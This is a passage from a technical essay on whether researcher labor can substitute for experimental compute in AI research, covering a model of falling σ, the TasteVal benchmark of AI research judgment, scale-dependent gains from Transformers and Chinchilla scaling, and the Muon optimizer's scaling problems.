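Savings of different kinds multiply, so catching all the bugs and stopping the losing runs a tenth of the way through would together make each chip about nine times as productive. In the debate that Davidson imagines for Forethought, both sides accept that labs will eventually have optimized their experiments as far as they can. They disagree about how fast progress will be by then and whether it will slow afterward.

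### A function in which σ falls

Let x be the amount of labor per unit of compute, and suppose that output per unit of compute is

$$f(x) = 1 + 9\left(1 - e^{-x}\right)$$

With no thinking, x is 0 and output is 1, as if the lab tried settings at random. The first unit of labor closes 63% of the gap between 1 and the ceiling of 10, and each further unit closes 63% of what remains. The agent's apple picking in Cunningham and Shetty's model follows a curve of the same shape, but their x is the total spent on the agent, and their model doesn't include compute. Here, doubling both labor and compute doubles the lab's output.

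Total output is K · f(L/K). One more unit of labor adds f′, and one more unit of compute adds f − xf′, because it also spreads the existing labor more thinly. The ratio of these marginal products is f′/(f − xf′). Differentiating its logarithm, and using the fact that f″ = −f′ for this function, shows that a 1% rise in x lowers the ratio by xf/(f − xf′) percent. σ is the reciprocal of that number:

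$$\sigma = \frac{f - xf'}{xf} = \frac{1}{x} - \frac{f'}{f}$$

The table also gives the values for a ceiling of 100, where 99 replaces 9 in the formula for f.

| Labor per unit of compute (x) | Output, ceiling 10 | σ, ceiling 10 | Output, ceiling 100 | σ, ceiling 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 5.6 | 10 | 1.4 |
| 0.39 | 3.9 | 1.0 | 33 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 6.7 | 0.51 | 64 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 9.9 | 0.19 | 99 | 0.19 |

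With a ceiling of 10, labor and compute are substitutes until x reaches about 0.39 and complements from then on. At that point the lab has made only a third of the gains that thinking can bring.

σ falls because the savings run out faster than they could under any constant σ. A ceiling alone doesn't make σ fall, since a CES function with σ constant at 0.71 has one too. Near that ceiling, each doubling of labor closes about a quarter of the remaining gap between output and the ceiling. In the function above, doubling x from 5 to 10 closes more than 99% of the gap.

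A lab would find this hard to notice in time. Starting from x = 0.1, three successive tenfold increases in labor multiply output by 3.6, 1.5 and 1.0. A CES function with σ fixed at about 0.55 fits the first two multipliers exactly and predicts 1.08 for the third. To detect the difference, the lab would have to raise its labor a thousandfold and then distinguish an 8% gain from no gain.

Raising the ceiling from 10 to 100 makes labor far more useful but lowers σ. At x = 1, output rises from 6.7 to 64 while σ drops from 0.51 to 0.43. For this function, σ equals the percentage gain in output from 1% more compute, divided by x. With a higher ceiling, thinking accounts for more of the output and compute for less, so σ falls. A low σ therefore does not mean that labor is of little use. A forecaster also needs to know how high the ceiling is and how far away it is.

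A falling σ doesn't guarantee a ceiling on output per unit of compute. If output per unit of compute were the square root of 1 + x, σ would be 1 + 2/x. It would fall from 21 at x = 0.1 to 1.4 at x = 5 but always stay above 1, and output per unit of compute would grow without limit as x rose.

### The same compute for every researcher

Finding out where labs are on such a curve would require keeping compute fixed and varying only the thinking. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) did something close to this in *TasteVal*. They built eight open-ended research tasks, which include choosing training data, training and fine-tuning language models, and protecting a model against adversarial prompts. Each researcher, either an AI model or a human expert, could use a single H100 chip for 40 hours. The tasks are secret so that solutions can't end up in training data, but Jaffe and Sherburn published one task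 that they didn't use. In that task, the researcher picks 500 million tokens (words or word fragments) from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages, and the score depends on how well a small model trained on them predicts text in all nine.

The researcher describes each experiment in words instead of writing code, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs it and reports the results. The researcher can follow the run and cancel it at any time. This setup keeps models from doing well just because they program well, but it also leaves out much of the compute that labor saves by avoiding bugs. Opus 4.8 performed about as well when it did both jobs itself as it did with a separate coding agent.

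Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid the experts to read up on the field first, and didn't let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. A model's compute multiplier is the compute the baseline needed to reach a given score, divided by the compute the model needed. If the best expert needed 40 hours of compute and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. The table shows some of the results. Final scores are scaled so that a naive solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1.

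| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Final score | Experiments proposed per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 37 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 | 23 |
| Best expert attempt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 49 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 | 25 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 | 24 |

Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, was 2.3 times as compute-efficient as the best expert attempt (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The leading models' compute-efficiency multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since then (confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0 months).

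Final scores have improved much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months over the whole period with no clear acceleration. The two trends are compatible because scores rise slowly late in a run, so a researcher with a slightly better approach can reach the expert's final score many hours earlier. The figures for Opus 5.5 would fit a score that rises by roughly a tenth whenever compute doubles. The 1.14 figure may be more informative for anyone who cares about the final result, but the compute multiplier is more useful for σ because it measures how much compute better thinking replaces.

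The models do not seem to be close to a ceiling on how much compute they can save, at least on these tasks. Near a ceiling, each further improvement in the models should replace less compute, but so far later improvements have replaced more. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the multiplier with the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability. Before GPT-5.2, the multiplier doubled with every 16 points on the index, and since then it has doubled with every 4.6 points.

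More thinking by the same model also helped. Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. Jaffe and Sherburn then made it generate at least 200,000 tokens between experiments unless the current experiment finished first. It began to write down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping a run, and it searched the literature more widely. Its estimated efficiency rose by a further factor of 1.38, for 53% more money, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes no gain. σ depends on how sharply the curve of efficiency against thinking bends, which the estimates are too noisy to show.

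The models also underused some simple ways to save compute. The strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. It canceled 0.6 experiments per run, compared with 5.4 for the experts, partly because it bundled several training runs into one experiment. Its multiplier was still 1.72, so a version that used these methods more could probably do more with the same chip.

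The gains did not come from new methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI researchers' final solutions, and it found no invented components in any of them. The experts' solutions had none either, and 72% of them were new combinations of known parts. A lab that relies on combining known parts could eventually run out of good combinations, but TasteVal doesn't show when that would happen.

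### What TasteVal leaves open

The main uncertainty is whether the gain holds for large experiments. All the tasks fit on one chip, and scoring usually takes less than ten minutes. Opus 5.5's multiplier stays between 2.0 and 2.4 from 10 to 40 hours of compute, which is reassuring, but that is only a fourfold range. An experiment near the frontier can use thousands of chips for weeks. If a lab must run such an experiment to check that a result holds at scale, as the section on the Muon optimizer discusses, better judgment about small experiments won't reduce the compute it needs.

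In one of Favaro and Clark's examples, AI agents at Anthropic worked on the problem of supervising a strong model with a weaker one. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

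Researchers in TasteVal can also see exactly how well they are doing, which is seldom possible in real research. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts did not attempt this version, but they would presumably have done worse on it too.

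Finally, the researchers can run only one experiment at a time. A multiplier of 2 means reaching a score in half the time on the same chip. A lab with half the chips wouldn't necessarily reach the score in the same time, because a large cluster runs many experiments at once and a researcher learns from their results only after the whole batch has finished.

These gaps matter for forecasts. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, which allows for a feedback loop driven only by better research taste. This raised the model's estimated chance of such a loop from 51% to 88%. They call the result a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast, since it assumes that judgment improves as fast in frontier research as on their tasks, and that the trend continues. The second assumption presupposes an answer to the question about σ, because if the multiplier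 can keep doubling, better thinking can increase the progress made with a fixed stock of chips without limit.

### Choosing the next step in real research

Favaro and Clark provide some evidence from everyday work at Anthropic. They selected 129 moments from sessions in early 2026 in which a researcher, working with Claude, had taken a detour. Several Claude models were given the session up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which was shown how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better. It rated Opus 4.5's proposal better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%.

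The sample favors the models because it consists of 129 moments when the researcher chose badly. As a check on the judge, Favaro and Clark ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, Mythos Preview would win roughly four times in ten. Favaro and Clark use the original sample mainly to compare model generations, and it works well for that. But it doesn't show how much compute a better choice would have saved, and a wrong turn can waste five minutes of reading logs or a week on a thousand chips.

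TasteVal also takes the research problem as given, so it doesn't count the experiments avoided by dropping a bad project before it starts. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well models judge pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for a human expert. The benchmark measures agreement with people's preferences, not whether the projects succeeded, so a model with better judgment than the researchers would lose points for disagreeing with them. Still, the result suggests that models are weaker at choosing problems than at choosing experiments.

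### When thinking can replace testing

How much compute good judgment can save depends on how predictable experimental results are. In *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, Cunningham describes innovation as a search for the lowest point in a landscape hidden by clouds. Each location is a possible design, its height is the cost of that design, and the only way to learn the height for certain is to go there. Cunningham distinguishes three types of landscape.

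In a random landscape, knowing the height at one point doesn't help predict the height at any other. A searcher can keep track of the points already visited, but more intelligence doesn't help. Plant breeders who simply select the best of each harvest are in this position, and the size and speed of their trials limit their progress. AI research has random parts too. Cunningham and Shetty mention new random seeds among the changes that helped in Karpathy's nanochat project, and no amount of thought could have predicted which seed would do well.

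In a rugged landscape, nearby points are similar but distant ones are unrelated. If a batch size of 512 works well, 600 probably will too, but that result is little help in predicting how well 10,000 will work. A simple rule for extrapolating from the nearest results is enough, so intelligence again adds little.

A regular landscape has a deeper pattern, so every result helps to predict all the others. Cunningham gives protein folding as an example of a field where AI can therefore help a great deal, and the draft also lists algorithm optimization as regular. On this view, AI can be valuable even where tests are expensive. A lab tests its most promising options first and stops when the next test would cost more than it is likely to gain.

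The pattern limits how many tests thinking can replace. Suppose a lab has 100 training recipes whose quality follows a bell curve, and thinking can reveal only the part of each recipe's quality that follows a pattern. If the pattern explains a quarter of the variation, the recipe that looks best is on average as good as the best of 6 chosen at random and tested. If it explains half, thinking replaces about 16 tests, and if it explains 80%, about 50. When half the variation follows the pattern and the rest is pure chance, a lab that understands the pattern completely can't get beyond 16 by thinking harder about the same recipes. But it can think of more recipes. With 10,000 to choose from, the figure would be nearly 200, provided the new ones are really different.

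This is one way σ could fall. While a lab is still working out the pattern, it can replace many experiments with thought. Once it understands the pattern, only the random part is left, and learning more takes compute.

Jaffe and Sherburn asked AI models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from four of their tasks, given each experiment's description and the run's earlier results. They divided each error by the typical change between one score and the next. Predicting that each score will match the last one gives an error of 0.61. To estimate how much error is unavoidable, the researchers repeated 24 of the experiments nine times each, and found that chance alone accounts for an estimated error of at least 0.21. The best models have closed about half of the gap between 0.61 and 0.21. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of it by late 2030, a much slower pace than the three-month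 doubling of the compute multiplier.

The remaining error of 0.21 comes from chance differences between runs of the same experiment. Real runs vary in the same way, so this error does not limit how much compute prediction can save. A model that reached 0.21 would be predicting the average result of an experiment, which tells a lab more than running it once. So results on these tasks largely follow a pattern, and thinking could still replace many more tests than it does today. But all 1,173 experiments ran on a single chip, and a pattern that holds at that size may not hold in a larger model.

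## From LSTMs to Transformers: gains that grow with scale

Until about 2017, the best language models were mostly LSTMs, short for long short-term memory networks. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. Each update of the summary depends on the one before, so a chip can't work on the whole text at once, and details from early in the text tend to get lost. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, replaces the running summary with an attention operation that compares each token directly with the earlier ones. This lets it process a whole text in parallel during training. Nearly all large language models today are Transformers.

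The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. Tiny Transformers need about an eighth of the compute that tiny LSTMs need to reach the same loss, and the gap is wider for larger models. A researcher who ran only a single small experiment would therefore have picked the right architecture but badly underestimated the gain.

Researchers usually measure an algorithmic improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach a given performance. Many forecasts use the same gain for models of every size. An improvement is scale-dependent if its gain changes with the amount of training compute.

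### What small models gained

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They began with ablations, swapping one modern component at a time for an older one in a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. It needed 17% more with an older activation function (the nonlinear step inside each layer), 44% more with an older way of encoding word order, and 67% more with a simpler optimizer than AdamW. Moving the normalization step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, back to its older position added 87%. Changing the learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

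Together, these changes improve efficiency by less than the product of their separate gains. For four of them, that product is 3.55, but reverting all four at once reduced training efficiency by a factor of only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it may run worse than it did in a Model T. Reverting one change at a time therefore exaggerates what each contributes. Across all the changes since the LSTM, the separate gains multiply to 21.7, but the measured gain is 7.9.

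The ablations explain less than a factor of 10. Adding published estimates for better datasets, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and the mixture-of-experts architecture, none of which Gundlach and colleagues tested, raises the total to about 76. Ho's figure is 290 times that total.

### Gains at larger scale

Most of the missing progress comes from how fast each architecture improves with compute. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar size, and fitted a curve to each family:

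$$\text{loss} = 1.9 + a\,T^{-\alpha}$$

T is training compute, and 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α determines how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks. It is 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer.

Because of this small difference, an LSTM needs compute proportional to T raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39, to match a Transformer trained with compute T. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows as T to the power 0.39, or by a factor of about 2.4 for every tenfold increase in T. The LSTM needs 7.9 times the Transformer's compute to get within 3.4 of the floor, and 29 times to get within 2.5.

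A 2017-style Transformer has an exponent of 0.089, close to that of a modern Transformer, so the later refinements tested in the ablations seem to help about equally at every size. Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs (arithmetic operations), their figure for training compute in 2023.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
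| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes that help equally at every size | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the progress. At 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the total gain could be as small as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement Moore's law would have brought over ten years.

The scale-dependent share may be even higher. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture of experts, in which only a few parts of a large network process each token, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, cites later work in which the gain is 7 or 20 times and grows with compute. Counting mixture of experts as scale-dependent, even at the original twofold gain, would raise the share from 88% to nearly 97%.

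### How small experiments misled researchers

Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling differ in how they divide training compute between model size and text. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so with fixed compute, a larger model must be trained on less text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded from experiments that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73. By this rule, a lab with ten times the compute should make its model 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put the exponent at about 0.5, which means model size and text should each grow about 3.2 times. Their model Chinchilla, trained by this rule, outperformed larger models trained with similar compute. By then, Kaplan's law had influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models.

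Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the gain from switching to Chinchilla's rule, assuming Chinchilla's law is correct. The formula gives the following values.

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Gain from switching |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 |
| 10²¹ | 1.8 |
| 10²² | 3.4 |
| 10²³ | 7.3 |
| 10²⁴ | 18 |

A lab that compared the two rules directly at 10¹⁹ FLOPs would have found no difference, but following Kaplan's rule at 10²⁴ FLOPs would waste about 94% of the compute.

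Kaplan's team looked for the best model size at each of many budgets and fitted a trend, rather than making such a direct comparison. This method should have given the right answer even at small scale. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) trace most of the error to how the team counted parameters. Kaplan left out the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers. Embeddings are a small share of a large model's parameters but can be most of a very small model's. Pearce and Song trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters and got an exponent of 0.49 with the embeddings counted and 0.74 without them.

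In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues found two further errors. They reproduced Kaplan's setup on a newer dataset and got an exponent of 0.84, near Kaplan's unadjusted value of 0.88. Counting the compute used by the network's last layer lowered it to 0.71. Kaplan's warmup, an initial phase in which the learning rate rises, had taken up most or all of the smallest models' useful training time, and shortening it lowered the exponent to 0.60. Tuning the optimizer separately for each model size then brought it to 0.50. Correcting the way Kaplan lowered the learning rate later in training, which Hoffmann's team had blamed, made little difference.

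Porian and colleagues used about as much compute as Kaplan had. Their final experiment and its tuning took about 1/1,600 of Chinchilla's compute, yet they predicted the best model size for Chinchilla's budget to within 15%. Better experimental design could therefore have caught the mistake in 2020 without large runs. But Porian and colleagues already knew the right answer, and even the team that discovered it had misdiagnosed the cause of the mistake.

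They also point out that all three errors shrink as models grow. A lab with enough compute to run larger experiments could have found the right exponent without noticing any of them. A lab with less compute needed someone to notice that a fixed warmup was too long for a small model. Labor and compute were substitutes here, but the labor required was rather demanding.

### Ideas that look bad in small models

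A small experiment can also make a useful idea look harmful. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) divide innovations into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help little or even do harm until models are large. They put the Transformer in the second group, with an estimated gain of 20 to 50 times based on translation results from 2017. They also tested several other innovations by training versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

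| Innovation | Sanderson's classification | Gain at 50 million | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The two above plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sparse attention saves work by comparing each token with only some of the earlier ones, and multi-query attention saves memory by sharing part of the calculation. A researcher who tried either only on the smaller model would probably have dropped it. Sanderson and colleagues warn against rejecting ideas based on small-model results alone.

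The experiment supports this warning only weakly. Neither method had a gain above 1, so the experiment shows a penalty shrinking with size, and it's a guess that the penalty would become a gain in still larger models. The reported losses also don't quite fit the reported gains, because both methods reached a lower loss than the baseline in the larger model, which should mean a gain of at least 1 by Sanderson's definition. The combined gain from the "independent" innovations fell from 3.48 in the smaller model to 1.80 in the larger one. If that trend is real, small experiments also make some ideas look better than they are, and a lab needs larger runs to weed those out.

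Sanderson classifies innovations by the scale at which they are useful, but notes that researchers often first find compute-dependent ones in small experiments. This matters for σ because an algorithm that needs a large training run to be useful doesn't necessarily need large experiments to be found.

### Training compute is a separate bottleneck

Cunningham and colleagues show what happens when algorithms need scale to be useful. The conventional assumption is that an AI system's capability C is the product of algorithmic quality A and training compute T, so a tenfold better algorithm is worth as much as ten times the compute. As an extreme alternative, they propose

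$$C = \min(A, T)\cdot T$$

With T = 1, raising A from 1 to 10 doesn't change capability, because the smaller of A and T is still 1. With T = 3, it triples capability from 3 to 9, and with T = 10, it raises it tenfold from 10 to 100. If training compute stops growing, capability can't rise above T², however good the algorithms become. Automated researchers could therefore develop much better algorithms without anyone having enough compute to benefit from them.

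This would weaken or stop a software intelligence explosion, but it isn't a fall in σ, which concerns the trade-off between researchers and experimental compute. Once A exceeds T in this model, better algorithms add nothing to capability, so neither the extra researchers nor the extra experiments used to find them are immediately useful. A lab in this position needs a larger training run. If it measured progress by the capability of its models, it could easily mistake a shortage of training compute for a shortage of experimental compute.

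σ is at stake when a lab could use a better algorithm but can't recognize it in small experiments. Suppose an idea makes training 20% less efficient at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, and its gain rises by 30% with each tenfold increase in compute. At 10²⁴ FLOPs, it would make training almost four times as efficient. If the lab tests ideas only at 10¹⁸, more researchers will produce more ideas of this kind and reject them all. Extra compute for larger tests would then be worth far more than extra researchers. This is also a reason to take seriously the second version of Whitfill and Wu's model, in which only experiments near the size of the largest training runs count.

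### Measuring the slope

The lab in this example could repeat the test at 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁶ FLOPs, which would take only 11% more compute. From the smallest test to the largest, the gains would be 0.47, 0.62 and 0.80, and the upward trend would suggest that the idea is worth a larger test. Gundlach and colleagues did essentially this. Their final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, a model from 2017, and were enough to reveal the difference in slope between LSTMs and Transformers. So small experiments could reveal both of the big scale-dependent changes, as long as researchers tested several sizes and set up each test properly.

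A slope measured on small models is a much weaker guide to the size of the gain in a large one. Gundlach's largest Transformer runs used around 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, so the extrapolation to 2023 covers nearly five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents were 25% smaller or larger, and the curves still agreed with the experiments at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the total gain would be between 485 and 35,860 instead of 3,360. If the coefficient a stayed fixed instead, the range would be 17 to 2.16 million, but most of those curves would no longer fit the experiments. Even the narrower range spans a factor of 74 over about six orders of magnitude, so the uncertainty roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute beyond 10¹⁶ FLOPs, and larger experiments would reduce it by shortening the extrapolation.

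This suggests one way for σ to fall. A lab that tests ideas at a single small size can save a great deal of compute by putting more thought into its experiments, for example by measuring slopes and tuning each model size separately. Once it does this well, the remaining uncertainty is whether the trend continues, and the obvious way to reduce that is to train a larger model. Neither Gundlach's data nor Sanderson's show how soon a lab would reach this point, because neither study varies the amount of labor. Better theory could also delay it. If researchers understood why the Transformer's exponent is higher, they might trust an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude.

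Slopes are also little help in predicting problems that start abruptly. Some training failures appear only in large models (discussed in the section on the Muon optimizer), and a smooth curve fitted to small runs does not predict them.

### How much to trust the history

The figure of 352 for the Transformer is relative to an LSTM that nobody has trained, which would need about 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs to match a Transformer at 2023 scale. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this, but they did check that a two-layer LSTM was no better than their one-layer version and that their Transformer's exponent agreed with Porian's. Earlier studies disagree about whether Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs. One on speech found that they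 do. Another, on translation, found little difference between Transformers and hybrids of the two, though it measured improvement with more data rather than more compute.

These results all concern loss, which may not track what models can do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, assumes in its main analysis that better algorithms raise capability equally at every training budget. It discusses how the gain might grow with the budget, but leaves measuring this to future work. For reinforcement learning, which is behind much of the recent progress in reasoning, Forethought thinks scale-dependence is likely but finds no conclusive evidence.

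Even if Gundlach's figures are right, researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because compute was growing, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. Researchers who will never have more than 10²⁰ FLOPs have little reason to look for a method that helps only at 10²⁴. If compute had stayed fixed, they might have looked for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic labs do to some extent today. Economists call this directed technical change. It resembles Jones's argument that people develop techniques to suit the inputs they have, and it would make substitution between labor and compute easier over time.

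A redesigned LSTM called xLSTM provides some support for this. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared this recurrent network with a Transformer in the style of Meta's Llama 2, using 672 training runs. xLSTM reached a lower loss for the same compute, from the smallest runs (2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs) to runs 30,000 times larger (8.5 × 10²² FLOPs). Some of the researchers work at NXAI, the company behind xLSTM, and the comparison doesn't include mixture-of-experts models. Gundlach's baseline is a generic LSTM of the kind available in 2012, so the 352-fold gap shouldn't be read as a limit on recurrent networks. However, xLSTM arrived long after the Transformer, and its developers had far more compute for testing it than anyone had in 2012.

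The objection makes it risky to assume that 88% of future progress will also depend on growing compute. It is weaker against the claim that researchers need large experiments. Cunningham and colleagues say a compute-poor world would lack large-scale algorithms partly because nobody there could validate them. But a lab whose compute stops growing at today's level doesn't need algorithms that help only at scales beyond its own largest training run. It only has to predict from its experiments what will work in that run. How far it has to extrapolate depends on the size of its experiments. A later section gives some idea of that size by looking at the compute behind the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

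Forethought argues that scale-dependence could raise or lower forecasts of progress with fixed compute. Past progress at constant compute was slower than people thought, which suggests that future progress would be slower too. But each increase in compute may also make new algorithms useful that were useless at smaller scales. If compute stopped growing soon after such an increase, AI researchers would still have most of these algorithms to explore. Forethought adds that they become easier to discover as compute grows, since even a badly implemented Transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin at today's scale. With enough compute, a lab needs less skill to notice a good idea. With fixed compute, it would soon find the obvious ideas and then need either more careful work or larger experiments to find the rest.

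## The Muon optimizer and the need for large test runs

Muon, the optimizer invented for the speedrun, cut training time there by 21% in October 2024, according to Cunningham and Shetty. Labs have since used it to train models with more than a trillion parameters. While scaling it up, developers ran into several problems that the speedrun had not revealed. These problems test the argument that σ falls because some effects appear only in large models.

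### How Muon works

After each batch of text, the training software calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error. The optimizer uses these numbers, called the gradient, to decide how far to move each weight. AdamW, long the standard optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so a weight with small but steady gradients moves about as far as one with large gradients. It also applies weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

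AdamW treats each weight separately, but most weights belong to matrices. Muon works on a whole matrix W at once. It takes the running average of the matrix's gradients, M, and uses its singular value decomposition:

$$M = U\Sigma V^{\top}, \qquad W \leftarrow W - \eta\,UV^{\top}$$

U and V contain the directions in which the gradient would change the matrix, Σ contains the strength of each direction, and η is the learning rate. A few strong directions usually dominate. Muon gives every direction the same strength by dropping Σ, so the model also learns from the weak ones.

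An exact decomposition at every step would be slow, so Muon uses the Newton–Schulz iteration. This scales M down and then applies a polynomial, usually five times, that pushes all the strengths toward 1. Each round multiplies the strength of a very weak direction by about 3.4, which comes to about 485 over five rounds. A direction whose strength is much less than 1/500 of M's overall size therefore stays well below 1. AdamW still handles the parameters that Muon doesn't suit, such as embeddings.

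### From a small contest to Kimi K2

*Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su et al., 2025), from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, reports that Muon's advantage shrank with larger models and more training text. Some weights and layer outputs kept growing until the 16-bit number format could no longer represent them precisely. Liu and colleagues added weight decay, which the original Muon lacked, and then trained a model with 800 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, about five times the usual amount for its size. Plain Muon learned faster at first, but Muon with weight decay ended up ahead of both plain Muon and AdamW.

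They also found that the size of Muon's updates depends on the shape of the matrix. In a matrix with A rows and B columns, the typical change to a weight is proportional to 1/√max(A, B), so weights in a 4,096 × 16,384 matrix move half as far as in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. Multiplying each update by 0.2 · √max(A, B) removes the difference and makes the updates about as large as AdamW's. With both changes, Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's compute to reach the same loss in models with 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters.

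The next problem arose during the development of Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. A transformer has many attention heads working in parallel, and each head gives every token a query and a key. The product of one token's query and another's key is a score, which determines how much weight the head gives the second token when it updates the first. Moonshot reports in *Kimi K2* (2025) that the largest scores soon exceeded 1,000 in a trial run of a model with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active. Scores this high usually make training unstable.

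One standard remedy, capping the scores, doesn't stop the underlying products from growing. Another, normalizing the queries and keys, didn't work with K2's attention design. Moonshot therefore developed QK-Clip, which checks each head's largest score after every update. If that score exceeds 100, QK-Clip shrinks the head's query and key weights to bring it back to 100. If the score is 400, it can halve both sets of weights. In the first 70,000 steps of K2's training, 12.7% of the heads needed clipping at least once, and after that none did. Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in the loss.

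Moonshot hypothesizes that Muon's updates push equally in all directions and so more often reinforce directions in which the weights are already large. Because an attention score depends on both query and key weights, doubling both quadruples it. The speedrun was unlikely to reveal this problem because its contestants had adopted normalized queries and keys. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports that a search for exploding scores in a small model with normalized attention found none. *Motif 3* (2026) also reports using QK-Clip with Muon, which added almost no computation because the model's attention code already calculates most of the values QK-Clip needs.

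### Does the advantage shrink in larger models?

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reported results much less favorable to Muon. It compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, tuning the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and weight decay) separately for each optimizer. The best optimizers, including Muon, were at most 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW in the smallest models and only about 1.1 times as efficient in the largest. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

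Wen and colleagues attribute many of the larger gains in earlier papers to badly tuned baselines. In a recipe that several of those papers had used, changing only the learning rate made AdamW twice as fast. Bad tuning doesn't explain Liu's result very well, because Liu and colleagues tuned AdamW with a grid search and then gave Muon the same settings. But even Liu's fitted curves imply that Muon's advantage shrinks by about 8% with every tenfold increase in compute, since loss falls with compute to the power 0.052 for Muon and 0.054 for AdamW. Because the exponents are rounded, the figure could be as little as 4% or as much as 12%. The Transformer's gain, in contrast, grew with scale.

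*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a better explanation for Wen's steep decline. Qiu and Chen's team used the same model shapes as Wen but adjusted the learning rate and weight decay for each size, following rules they derived or tested for each optimizer. Muon was then about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW at every size from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they adjusted Muon's settings by a rule that suits AdamW, its efficiency in the largest model fell below 1.1 times that of AdamW.

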